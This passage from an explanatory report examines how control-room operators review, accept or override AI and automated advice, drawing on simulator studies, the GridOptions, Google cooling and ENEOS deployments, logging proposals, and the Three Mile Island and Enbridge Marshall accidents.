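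Watkins and colleagues found that management by exception sped up responses in some tasks but didn't consistently reduce workload. Sometimes it increased workload, particularly the feeling of time pressure and particularly in the simpler tasks. An owner who removes the approve button to relieve a busy operator may therefore make her feel more rushed as she monitors the system. Trust in the automation was about the same in both designs. People who expected automation to be perfect reported higher workload and performed less consistently, so asking about this expectation might help a training manager decide who needs extra practice.

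Each crew had one real participant, and researchers following scripts played the other two members. This made the sessions comparable, although a scripted colleague might not point out that a gauge looks wrong. The experiments provide evidence about the workload of approving and monitoring, but not about whether a real crew would stop a member from approving a mistake.

### Can students stand in for operators?

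Most of what is known about wrong advice comes from studies of students. The NRC has studied whether professionals behave the same way, though it focused mainly on workload. Its research programme used three kinds of task: checking a value, watching gauges for an abnormal reading and operating a control. In the first two experiments, students did these tasks on simplified panels. In the third, former operators did them on a simulator restored to its full complexity. Hughes and colleagues report similar trends in the two groups' workload and performance.

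A fourth experiment tested whether results from a digital simulator carry over to a traditional control room with physical switches. Forty-eight former operators from commercial or naval reactors worked in pairs, 15 pairs in the full-scale room and nine at touchscreens. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the digital simulator's results carry over under some conditions.

Similar trends mean that the same tasks tended to be hard for both groups, not that both made the same number of errors. The researchers had also cut the number of controls on the students' panels by 43% so that the job would be about as complex for a student as the full set was for an operator. This is sensible for studying workload, but it makes the study a poor test of how much expertise helps, because it removes some of the difficulty that experts have learned to handle.

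The tasks also required little judgement. A researcher playing the senior operator read out instructions, and the participant found the right gauge or switch and reported back. Nobody had to diagnose a fault or refuse an instruction. Watkins and colleagues therefore limit their claim to tasks that depend on practised skills and rules.

Student results probably carry over well for questions such as whether an hour of watching gauges is more tiring than an hour of operating controls. There is much less reason to expect a licensed crew to accept wrong diagnoses at the 43% or 5% rates found with AutoCAMS. A second operator may spot a contradiction that a student working alone would miss, but students rarely face the pressure of a supervisor waiting for their approval. Without a direct comparison, nobody can say which influence is stronger.

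### Testing licensed crews with wrong AI advice

None of the experiments described here gave full licensed crews wrong advice from an AI system and counted how often they followed it. Such a study is feasible. Idaho National Laboratory has already run a pilot in which licensed operators used a simulator with indicators deliberately set to show false values.

The hardest part would be finding enough crews. Suppose a utility wants to know whether crews catch more wrong advice if they have to enter their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A crew can encounter its first wrong recommendation only once, so the utility has to compare different crews. With four crews in each group, the difference would be statistically significant only if all four crews in one group followed the advice and none in the other did. The table gives the approximate number of crews needed for an 80% chance of detecting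 smaller differences.

| Follow the wrong advice with the usual design | Follow it with the new design | Crews needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 64 |
| 20% | 5% | 152 |
| 40% | 20% | 164 |

Even estimating how often crews accept bad advice takes more than a handful of crews. If all eight crews in a study reject the advice, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 31%. If all 60 crews in a larger study reject it, the upper limit falls to about 5%.

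No single laboratory is likely to recruit 160 crews, but the nuclear industry trains far more operators than that every year. If each station has five crews, 32 stations could supply the 160 by each adding one wrong recommendation to an exercise they already run. The NRC's SACADA database already records how licensed operators perform in training scenarios. The harder part may be getting the stations to agree on the scenario and keep it secret until every crew has done it.

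As in the AutoCAMS experiments, the exercise should begin with correct recommendations, and another group of crews should face the same fault without any AI. The wrong recommendation should be plausible and come from the systemic group, for example a diagnosis based on a drifting sensor. In half the sessions, the main display should include a second instrument that contradicts the advice, and in the other half the crew should have to look for it elsewhere.

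Researchers should count both the wrong recommendations that crews accept and the correct ones they reject. They should also record what each person checked, who first expressed doubt and how the supervisor responded. These records would distinguish a crew in which nobody noticed the contradiction from one in which a junior operator noticed it but the supervisor approved the advice anyway. A better display or more practice would address the first problem, but the second requires a supervisor who listens to operators' doubts.

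## Records and surveys from systems in use

Working sites can provide evidence that simulators can't, because their operators use a tool for months or years with real equipment at stake. However, nobody deliberately gives these operators wrong advice, and most published results come from owners and vendors, who have little reason to publicise failures. A site's own records could show how often operators refuse advice. The published accounts of the three systems below describe savings, limits and ways to stop the software, but none reports how many recommendations operators accepted, changed or rejected.

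### GridOptions: one decision each evening

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Its GridOptions tool searches for ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing the connections inside substations. Lines in a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, and opening a coupler, the switch between two busbars, reroutes the power. Switching connections this way costs far less than redispatch, in which the grid company pays power stations to change their output.

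*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covers nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. It can suggest layouts with up to three open couplers, but it can't operate a switch. In the evening, an operator compares strategies for the next day. Each strategy is a timetable of substation layouts. For every hour, the screen shows the heaviest line loading with all equipment working and the heaviest loading if any one element failed. The operator can refuse a strategy by choosing another or by keeping the default, in which every coupler stays closed.

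The optimiser can produce 20 to 30 strategies for each day, but operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it, so TenneT chose not to give them a new set every evening. In the first deployment, the tool tested a fixed shortlist against each day's forecast. The developers update the shortlist periodically, for example monthly, after going through new strategies with the operators. Much of the review therefore takes place in a meeting with plenty of time, and in the evening the operator only has to judge whether a familiar strategy suits the next day.

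Viebahn and his co-authors report that fairly simple strategies can often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. This is the calculated effect of the tool's proposals, so it doesn't show how often operators followed them. The calculations also use the same forecasts as the recommendations, and the developers acknowledge that such forecasts are usually flawed. An operator who checks a strategy only on the GridOptions screen is therefore unlikely to catch a forecast error, much like the one who checks a drifting pressure sensor against itself.

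TenneT's operators do have another check. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight of them over two half-shifts and spoke with four. In one incident, the loading on part of the grid reached 110% although the forecast had shown no congestion there. When it reached 120%, the operator worked out two ways to reroute the power, tested them in the live control system and rejected both as inadequate. A tool that relied on the forecast would have had no basis for a suggestion. Koster found that operators compared GridOptions' suggestions with their own judgement, and that they cross-checked systems before deciding partly because they were responsible for the result.

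All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in a study by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four of the eight needed no help. Average trust in AI tools was 69 out of 100, on a questionnaire whose wording the paper doesn't reproduce. The best scores, 92 for usability and zero for workload, came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked because they did so well on the tasks. The study is good evidence that operators can use the tool, but the researchers point out that they didn't test what happens when the AI gives worse advice, so it doesn't show whether operators can catch the tool's mistakes.

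The three operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open a drawing of the exact switches to move, because they already knew which ones. An auditor who saw only that the drawing was unopened couldn't tell whether the operator already knew the switches or was careless.

Koster said in October 2025 that GridOptions was at an early stage of development. DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) lists machine-learning optimisation of the grid's layout among TenneT's measures against congestion, but does not name the tool.

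### Sound proposals that operators turn down

Operators can have good reasons to refuse advice that is technically correct. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed layouts to operators at European grid companies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" To improve later recommendations, the researchers turned the operators' reasons for refusing into rules for the software, such as keeping the number of switching actions low and coordinating with neighbouring grids.

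Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026) presented seven of their software's solutions to operating staff from all four of Germany's national grid companies (*Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut*). The staff found all seven plausible at first sight, and the solutions all later passed a more exact power-flow check. But the operators said some actions might not be worth the effort, for example because they would have to coordinate with power station staff. The software's model left out this effort. An analyst using the break-even model could easily count such a refusal as right advice wrongly rejected, even though the operator was accounting for effort that the software ignored.

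*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a similar tool that planners at two European grid companies are trying. The German planning stage in which operators choose a layout takes about 45 minutes, and Belgian operators aim to finish in under 30. The tool is designed to finish within 15 minutes, leaving roughly 30 minutes for review in Germany and 15 in Belgium. It doesn't check short-circuit currents or whether the grid would settle after a sudden disturbance, so operators have to run those studies if they are needed. This is a more useful job for the reviewer than looking over the tool's calculations, because the software hasn't already done it.

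An operator may also give simplicity more weight than the software does. In one test case, the best layout left 905 megawatts of overload and required splitting two substations and disconnecting two lines or transformers. Another left 918 megawatts but required only two disconnections. The researchers expect operators to prefer the second, because each extra switching action adds risk and the 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds a typical forecast error.

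Such tools are spreading. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found them partially developed and operational at 13 grid companies, but considers the technology to be at an early stage. Some grid software already acts by itself. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss grid, uses an AI tool that decides how much balancing power the grid needs and activates it automatically, while operators check on it regularly (Swissgrid, 2026).

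### Google's cooling system: from advice to control

Google first used AI to advise operators on running the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that cool its data centres. Its AI subsidiary DeepMind reported in 2016 that following the AI's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In a 2018 blog post, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the two companies said they had stopped asking people to carry out the recommendations because operators, though they had learned some useful techniques from the AI, told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision.

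In the version described in 2018, the AI controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and chooses the most efficient one that meets the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators define the boundaries, which Google deliberately made narrow, although this reduced the savings. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and conventional automatic rules then take over. Google reported average energy savings of about 30% after some months.

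A decision every five minutes is 288 a day, too many for anyone to review carefully while doing another job. The change is reasonable for cooling, where the conventional controls can take over smoothly. The post gives no figures for how often operators left AI control and no reasons why they did. It is also eight years old, so it is weak evidence of how Google cools its data centres now.

### ENEOS Materials: 35 days without a takeover

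At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant had tried to automate the job with conventional controls and failed.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, gives an ENEOS manager's account of how AI took control. Engineers trained the software on a simulator built from plant data, and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months, the AI only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed those they accepted into the control system.

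The published accounts do not include counts of the recommended settings that operators accepted, changed or rejected. If the AI made a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators would have made about 17,500 decisions over six months. A record of those decisions would be unusually good evidence of how quickly people stop checking.

The AI then took direct control of the valves, within fixed rules and with the plant's alarms, interlocks and safety systems still in service. Operators can stop it and return to the ordinary control system. It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control and that control was stable over the following year. The manager said in 2026 that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused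 by the model.

Operators may have had reason to intervene during the month without a takeover. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a collection of interviews with the plant's staff, one of them recalls that operators phoned several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The magazine Chemical Processing reports that the project required the column to run entirely under AI control for at least 30 days before a scheduled shutdown. An operator who stopped the software on day 20 would have put that target at risk.

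The calls show that operators can want to take over several times in a period with no recorded takeovers. The operators had a working stop function, but apparently some of them weren't sure they had the authority to use it alone. The calls don't show that the AI was wrong, and the good product suggests that it wasn't.

The staff now say they are comfortable with the AI and have learned from watching it, and one put its reliability at 100%. Four years of good performance justify a lot of confidence, but they might also lead people to stop checking the AI. The interviewees describe going back to ordinary control as simple. However, ordinary control never handled these two valves well, so stopping the AI for long presumably means adjusting them by hand again. The operators who did this every 15 minutes in 2021 can probably still do it, but someone who joined in 2024 may never have tried. ENEOS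 has named the retirement of experienced staff as a problem for the industry.

The three cases suggest that how often a decision comes up largely determines whether a person or the AI makes it. Google and ENEOS first used AI to advise operators, then gave it direct control of decisions that came every few minutes. TenneT's operators have one main choice to make each evening, and they still make it themselves. An owner who plans to have a person approve frequent small adjustments will probably face pressure to remove that person, and some of it may come from the operators.

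### Model predictive control: the longer record

Refineries have used model predictive control for decades, so it is the best available guide to how operators treat an optimiser over the long term. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict its behaviour over the next minutes or hours, then moves several setpoints or valves together. It calculates the most profitable operation within upper and lower limits, many of which the operator can change.

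The operator can therefore override the controller in at least three ways. She can switch it off, remove one valve from its control, or narrow the limits on a variable until the controller can barely change it. For example, if the controller may set a temperature between 80 and 90 degrees and she changes the limits to 84.9 and 85.1, she is now choosing the temperature even though the controller is still on.

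Engineers often judge these controllers by their service factor, the share of time they are switched on. By that measure, a controller looks fully accepted even if operators have narrowed its limits. An owner who wants to know how often operators overrule it also has to count changes to the limits and record how long each one lasted.

Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues studied how refinery operators worked with these controllers for *The MPC Elucidator* (2002), and designed displays to help them understand what the controller was doing. The displays address a familiar problem in refineries. A controller that moves five things at once to satisfy a limit somewhere else can appear to be making a mistake, and an operator who can't see the reason may switch it off. Jamieson later ran the nuclear experiment on the lumberjack effect.

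Operators are sometimes right to switch off the AI system. The model may no longer match the plant after engineers have replaced a heat exchanger, or a sensor may have failed. A switch-off shows that the operator was dissatisfied, but investigators must find out whether the model, the display or the operator's training needs attention.

This experience contradicts laboratory findings that people accept whatever the computer recommends, possibly because operators see the effects of a predictive controller on every shift and have to deal with any trouble it causes. A tool that diagnoses rare faults may be wrong once a year, which gives them little chance to learn when to doubt it. The refinery record is therefore a better guide to AI that continuously adjusts a process, like the ENEOS controller, than to AI that gives advice in an emergency.

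### One override rate, two explanations

In the symbols of the break-even model, the share of all recommendations that an operator rejects is

override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Very different values can produce the same rate, as in these invented examples.

| | Good tool, careful operator | Poor tool, inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is wrong (e) | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong advice rejected (h) | 90% | 10% |
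| Right advice rejected (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong recommendations followed, per 1,000 | 1 | 90 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell these two control rooms apart. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2% in a year, the vendor may have improved the software, or the operators may have learned when its advice is right, stopped checking it, or learned that rejecting it leads to awkward questions.

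A high rejection rate doesn't prove much either. Operators may reject sound advice because following it takes more effort than it saves, as the German operators said of some proposals. To tell these explanations apart, an owner has to find out which recommendations were wrong, including the approved ones that did no visible harm.

### What surveys can add

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations included an industry survey. Surveys of companies can show how many use AI tools, but not whether an operator checked a recommendation before approving it.

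Asking the operators themselves is better but has limits. In the AutoCAMS experiments, some students opened every reading they needed and still didn't take in what it showed. They could honestly have told a survey that they had checked the diagnosis. Questions about trust are also limited, because a rating of 69 out of 100 may be too high for one tool and too low for another.

Operators can report some facts that logs don't contain, such as when they last ran the process by hand or whether they feel free to refuse a recommendation. A good question would be, "In the past month, did you want to reject a recommendation but approve it anyway?" At Yokkaichi, a similar question about stopping the AI might have revealed the worries behind the phone calls. The survey should be anonymous, and with a group as small as TenneT's eight senior operators, someone outside the company should probably run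 it.

A survey by the SANS Institute, which trains people in cyber security, asked about a different ability, and 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The other 85% may include sites that could run at reduced output or for a shorter time. Respondents may also not run the process themselves, so the figure is better treated as an estimate of preparedness than as a measured result.

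The finding matters for override because an operator who rejects the software's control needs another way to run the plant. Suppose she suspects that someone has tampered with an AI controller. If the crew can run the plant without it for a week, she can switch it off and let engineers investigate. If they can do so for only a day, she may have to choose between shutting down the plant and using software she distrusts, and her supervisor will have a strong reason to persuade her that the software is fine.

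Switching off one AI tool is usually much less drastic than losing the whole control system. An operator who stops using GridOptions still has her ordinary displays and studies, and Google's data centres return to automatic rules. But at Yokkaichi, 48 hours without the AI could mean adjusting the two valves manually at the old pace, for a total of about 192 rounds. An owner could test this by having each crew run the column manually for a full shift once or twice a year and recording steam use and product quality.

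The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and cybersecurity. It argues that a central aim of US policy on AI security should be to keep infrastructure running during disruption. For a control room, part of that aim is making sure the crew can switch the software off without disrupting operations.

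### A log that can tell review from routine approval

A proposal from Warsaw University of Technology would produce something close to the record that industrial sites lack. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned assistant for operators of a detector at the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The system would record the times of the first anomaly and of the operator's actions, and compare every command with the AI's recommendation.

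This would be a good start, but an operator's rating can't reveal an error she missed. The developers also hope to see fewer manual interventions per shift, but that number would also fall if operators stopped paying attention. An industrial owner needs someone to judge the advice later, with better information than the operator had. The table lists what such a log should contain.

| Entry | What to record | What it helps to establish |
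|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | The exact recommendation, the software version, and the readings used and their age | Whether the advice was reasonable on the data available |
| Evidence opened | The displays she opened before deciding and, for a sample, the values she read | Whether she had any information that the AI lacked |
| Time taken | The time from display to decision, and the other alarms active | Whether a check was possible, and whether she was too busy to make one |
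| Decision | Accepted, changed, rejected or expired, and any request for permission to refuse | How often she disagreed, including when someone overruled her |
| Reason | A few words for every change and rejection, and for a random sample of approvals | Whether she found an error, saw an extra cost or followed a habit |
| Outcome | What the process did, and an engineer's later verdict on the advice | Which approvals and rejections were right |

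A single entry is not enough to show whether an operator reviewed the advice properly. A three-second approval may be reasonable if the operator had been watching the same trend for ten minutes, and she may leave a drawing unopened because she already knows the substation. Approvals that are quick, made without independent evidence and later found to be wrong are much stronger evidence that review has become routine.

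Rejected advice is the hardest to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened. Engineers can run it through a simulator afterwards using the actual conditions. GridOptions' developers have suggested a similar check, re-evaluating strategies with real-time data instead of the forecast.

Suppose a site logs 1,000 recommendations in three months, and operators reject 20 of them. Engineers examine all 20 and find that 8 were wrong. They also examine a random 200 of the 980 approvals and find 2 that were wrong, which suggests about 10 among all the approvals. The operators caught about 8 of 18 wrong recommendations, or 44%. They also rejected 12 correct ones, a little over 1% of all correct recommendations. The owner can put both rates into the break-even model.

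The 45% is a rough estimate. With only 2 wrong approvals in a sample of 200, the true number among all 980 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 35, so the operators may have caught anywhere from 19% to 80% of the wrong advice. To narrow this range, the owner would need to examine more approvals, perhaps concentrating on the kinds of advice that could do the most damage. An audit of only the rejections could not estimate this rate.

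The log also has to suit the pace of the work. An operator who makes one choice an evening can write down her reasons, but one who handles 96 recommendations a day doesn't have time to explain each one. For the busier operator, the software should record the first four entries automatically, except for the spoken requests and the values she read. It should ask for a reason only when she changes or rejects the advice and for a few approvals chosen at random, often enough that she expects to explain approvals too. Managers should keep the log out of individual performance ratings, or operators will soon learn to give the reasons that earn good ratings.

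## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can reconstruct a real decision minute by minute from alarm logs, recorded phone calls and sworn testimony. They study only cases that ended badly, so they can't tell how often overrides fail. The three accidents in this section, at a nuclear plant, on an oil pipeline and on a power grid, involved conventional automation such as protection systems, alarms and leak-detection software, not AI advice.

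Operators advised by AI would be in a similar position to the operators in these accidents, who had to decide what to believe from a few readings, their training and their colleagues' opinions. The kinds of error are less comparable. An alarm follows fixed rules and, unlike a language model, can't produce arguments for its output. A language model might also point out evidence that everyone in the room has missed. The accidents are therefore useful for finding weak points in a control room, but not for estimating how often AI would mislead the people in it.

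### Three Mile Island: overriding a system that was right

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down within seconds. The valve should have closed about ten seconds after it opened, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

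The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Operators learned in training to keep watching the water level in this tank, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979). A high enough level meant the system had enough water, and a low one meant it needed more.

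About two minutes into the accident, with the pressure falling, two emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. That was the right response to a leak, but the President's Commission found that the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water. Without a cushion of steam in the pressurizer, a small change in the amount of water can cause a large swing in pressure and damage the pipes.

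| What the operators saw | What they took it to mean | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The pressurizer level was high and rising | The system had plenty of water | Water was expanding, then boiling, elsewhere in the system and pushing up into the pressurizer |
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve had closed | The light showed only that the power that opened the valve was off |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | The valve had been leaking slightly for some time | Steam was pouring through the open valve |

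The level gauge correctly measured the water in one tank. The operators used it to judge the water in the whole system, which normally works because the rest of the system is full of liquid. The valve light had the same flaw as the pump signal in the invented setpoint case, since it showed a command and not the valve's position.

Operators could have corrected the mistake using two other readings, temperature and pressure. Water at 600°F boils when the pressure falls below about 1,540 pounds per square inch, and the plant normally ran at more than 2,100. The control room displayed both readings, but no display combined them to show directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. Operators had to work that out while more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

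The override was wrong because it cut back the pumps, the one thing making up for the leak. At full flow the pumps would have added 60,000 gallons in an hour, but at the reduced rate they added less than 6,000. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. About 40% of the fuel melted, according to *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Miyake and colleagues, 2023). The containment building held most of the radiation, and the Commission expected too few cancer deaths, if any, to ever be detected. It put the direct cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

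The earlier break-even examples assumed that following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. At Three Mile Island, rejecting the right action led to the disaster. An owner who lets operators override an AI system has to estimate the harm from both errors for each kind of action, and may reasonably make some automatic actions harder to cancel than others.

### Trained to make the mistake

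The operators at Three Mile Island were formally qualified. They held licences and had done better than the national average in the licensing process, according to BTW Media's account of the findings of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). The Commission nevertheless found their training "greatly deficient" for serious accidents, and found that the plant's procedures could be read as telling the operators to do what they did.

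An earlier incident at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had given warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They then closed a second valve to stop the leak, and the core was unharmed. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions. The company had still not sent any when the Three Mile Island accident happened, thirteen months after the memo.

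The Atomic Insights blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* uses the early cutback to defend the crew. It accepts that they made errors, but only after events had gone beyond what anyone then understood about such reactors. This defence is persuasive for the first few minutes but weaker for the next two hours, when the low pressure gave the crew a continuing reason to doubt their explanation. But the plant's managers and engineers also had trouble working out what was happening, so bringing in more senior people was not certain to help.

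The Commission also criticised the assumption, common in AI oversight policies, that a human operator makes a system safer. Roger Mattson, a division director at the NRC, testified to a mindset in which "the operator was a force for good", so leaving the operator out of a safety analysis seemed cautious. Analysts had studied huge pipe breaks, which equipment had to handle because they happened too fast for people to respond. They had paid much less attention to small leaks, which gave operators time to help or do harm.

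Other investigations had named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Commission agreed that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it traced the reasons for those actions to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC. The NRC fined the utility $155,000.

The changes went well beyond the individuals. According to Hall and colleagues, the NRC required each plant to have a training simulator and licence candidates to pass an examination on one. Emergency scenarios and teamwork became standard parts of training, and operators learned to protect the core's cooling first, whatever alarms were sounding. Plants also had to install an instrument that showed directly whether the relief valve was open and another that showed how close the cooling water was to boiling. These instruments probably helped more than telling operators to be careful would have, because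 they showed what the crew had been unable to work out.

### Marshall: explaining the alarm away

The Marshall accident is closer to the problem of AI advice because a specialist gave the operator a diagnosis. The Canadian company Enbridge operated its Line 6B oil pipeline across Michigan from a control room in Edmonton. Software compared the oil entering each section with the oil leaving it and sounded an alarm if too much was missing. An analyst then interpreted the alarm.

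The analysts could attribute the missing oil to column separation rather than a rupture. Column separation occurs when the pressure in a pipeline drops so low that some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. Oil pumped into the line then fills the gap instead of reaching the far end. A rupture also causes less oil to arrive than was pumped in, so the two conditions can look much the same on a screen.

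NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the US accident investigators' report, gives the sequence in Eastern time.

| Time, 25–26 July 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures near Marshall during a planned shutdown. Three alarms appear almost at once |
| 6:03 p.m. | The leak-detection software gives its most severe alarm |
| 6:05 p.m. | The first analyst attributes it to column separation. The alarm soon clears, as such alarms do when the flow stops |
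| About 8 p.m. | A new shift takes over. The incoming operator hears nothing about the alarms |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell of gas or oil |
| 4:04 a.m. | The operator restarts the line. Leak alarms return within minutes, and a second analyst blames column separation |
| 5:03 a.m. | The operator shuts the line down |
| 7:20 a.m. | The operator restarts it with a supervisor's approval |
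| 7:52 a.m. | The operator shuts it down again |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager advises against sending someone to look, and is content with a third restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker phones to report oil in a creek. Enbridge starts closing valves within a minute |

The pipeline released about 843,000 gallons of crude oil, and Enbridge pumped about 683,000 of them, or 81%, into the broken line during the two restarts. If Enbridge had kept the line shut, the spill would have been roughly 160,000 gallons, so the decisions to restart did much more damage than the original mistake.

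### The authority to stop and the person who knew best

The operators had final authority to stop the flow, and the NTSB found that they could do so without fear of repercussions from the company. The analyst had no authority over them. His job was to judge whether the leak-detection software was working properly.

In practice, the analyst led the team. Before the second restart, a shift lead asked him whether the alarm was valid. The analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The on-call supervisor said the cause was either a leak or column separation, then told the shift lead to try again.

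Calling the alarm "false" could mean that it gave no useful information or that there was no leak. The analysts' written procedure told them to report that the software was unreliable and that the decision to start the line was the operator's. Such a report leaves open whether there is a leak, but the control room understood that there was none. The analyst later told investigators that checking the pressures for a leak was the operator's job, while the operator and his supervisors were relying on the analyst's diagnosis. An AI tool could cause the same confusion if its screen showed "no fault found" both when it had ruled out a fault and when it lacked the data to tell.

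During the first restart, the operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". After the second, he said, "Something about this feels wrong." The terminal operator had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, but the analyst dismissed it.

Experience helps explain why nobody pressed the point. The operator had been in the job for three and a half years, while the analyst had spent more than 20 years as an operator. The operator assumed that the shift leads knew at least as much as he did, but Enbridge had chosen them largely for their leadership skills and didn't regularly test their technical knowledge. A less experienced operator might defer to an AI system with a good record for much the same reason, even with written authority to reject its advice.

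The control room had evidence that could separate the two explanations without relying on the software.

- Column separation usually forms near high ground, and the land around Marshall was fairly flat.
- The pressure just downstream of Marshall stayed at or below 4 pounds per square inch however hard the operator pumped.
- Shortly before the first restart ended, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons in almost an hour.

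Even if the pumps had averaged only half that rate, 64% of the oil would still have been missing. Enbridge's procedures called for the same response as to a confirmed leak if more than 10% was missing.

Staff also took the lack of phone calls as evidence that the pipeline had not ruptured. The regional manager argued that in such good weather somebody would have noticed a rupture and phoned. People had noticed a smell and were phoning 911, but the emergency services didn't connect it with an oil pipeline and never contacted Enbridge.

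### A rule that people had learned to stretch

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff mistook a rupture in Minnesota for column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) calls the circumstances and mistakes nearly identical to those at Marshall. Enbridge responded to the 1991 spill with a "ten-minute rule", which required staff to shut down a line if they could not explain an alarm within ten minutes.

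At Marshall, the first restart lasted 59 minutes and the second lasted 32. A shift lead relied on an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a line with known column separation. One operator told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. Enbridge's plan for a worst-case spill assumed staff would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes. PHMSA (2012), the US pipeline regulator, found that Enbridge had not carried out its suspected-leak or emergency procedures when the first alarms sounded.

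False alarms made the rule tiresome to follow. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, told Inside Climate News that 99 out of 100 such alarms are false (*Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*). But in the previous year, Line 6B had produced only three alarms that staff attributed to column separation, and none came from near Marshall. The operators' general experience with these alarms was therefore a poor guide to this one.

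Even the 99-in-100 figure doesn't justify a restart without a check. The cleanup had cost about $767 million by October 2011. Crudely assuming that cost rose in proportion to volume, the restarts accounted for about $620 million. If one in every 100 alarms meant a leak of that size, a company would break even by spending $6.2 million to check each alarm. Most leaks are smaller, so the sensible figure is lower, but sending someone to drive out and look costs far less.

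### Who answered for Marshall, and what changed

NTSB attributed the accident to "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge, including years of failing to repair known cracks, and criticised PHMSA's weak oversight. PHMSA proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million for 24 violations. Enbridge temporarily moved three operators and two shift leads out of the control room and replaced the executives in charge of it. Elish's moral crumple zone fits only part of this outcome, because the operators bore some of the consequences but the official findings also faulted Enbridge and PHMSA.

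In 2016 Enbridge agreed to pay $177 million to settle claims over this spill and another, both in 2010. *Enbridge to pay $177 million for US oil pipeline spills* (2016) lists $62 million in civil penalties and at least $110 million for preventing spills. The preventive work includes better leak detection and control-room operations, according to the Department of Justice's *United States, Enbridge Reach $177 Million Settlement After 2010 Oil Spills*.

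Under the settlement (EPA, 2016), the operator, a leak-detection analyst and a senior technical adviser must all respond to an alarm. None of them can hide the alarm window, which changes appearance and sounds again after ten minutes. The alarm stays active until they shut the line down or all three verify that they have accounted for the missing oil, confirmed the cause and ruled out a leak.

The requirement to account for missing oil is probably the best of these safeguards. Requiring three signatures adds less protection than it seems to, because at Marshall an operator, two shift leads and a supervisor all accepted one analyst's mistake. Under the accounting requirement, anyone who cited "column separation" to clear an alarm would also have to show where the oil had gone. An owner could apply the same rule to AI by requiring evidence from another source before anyone dismisses an alarm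 on the software's advice.

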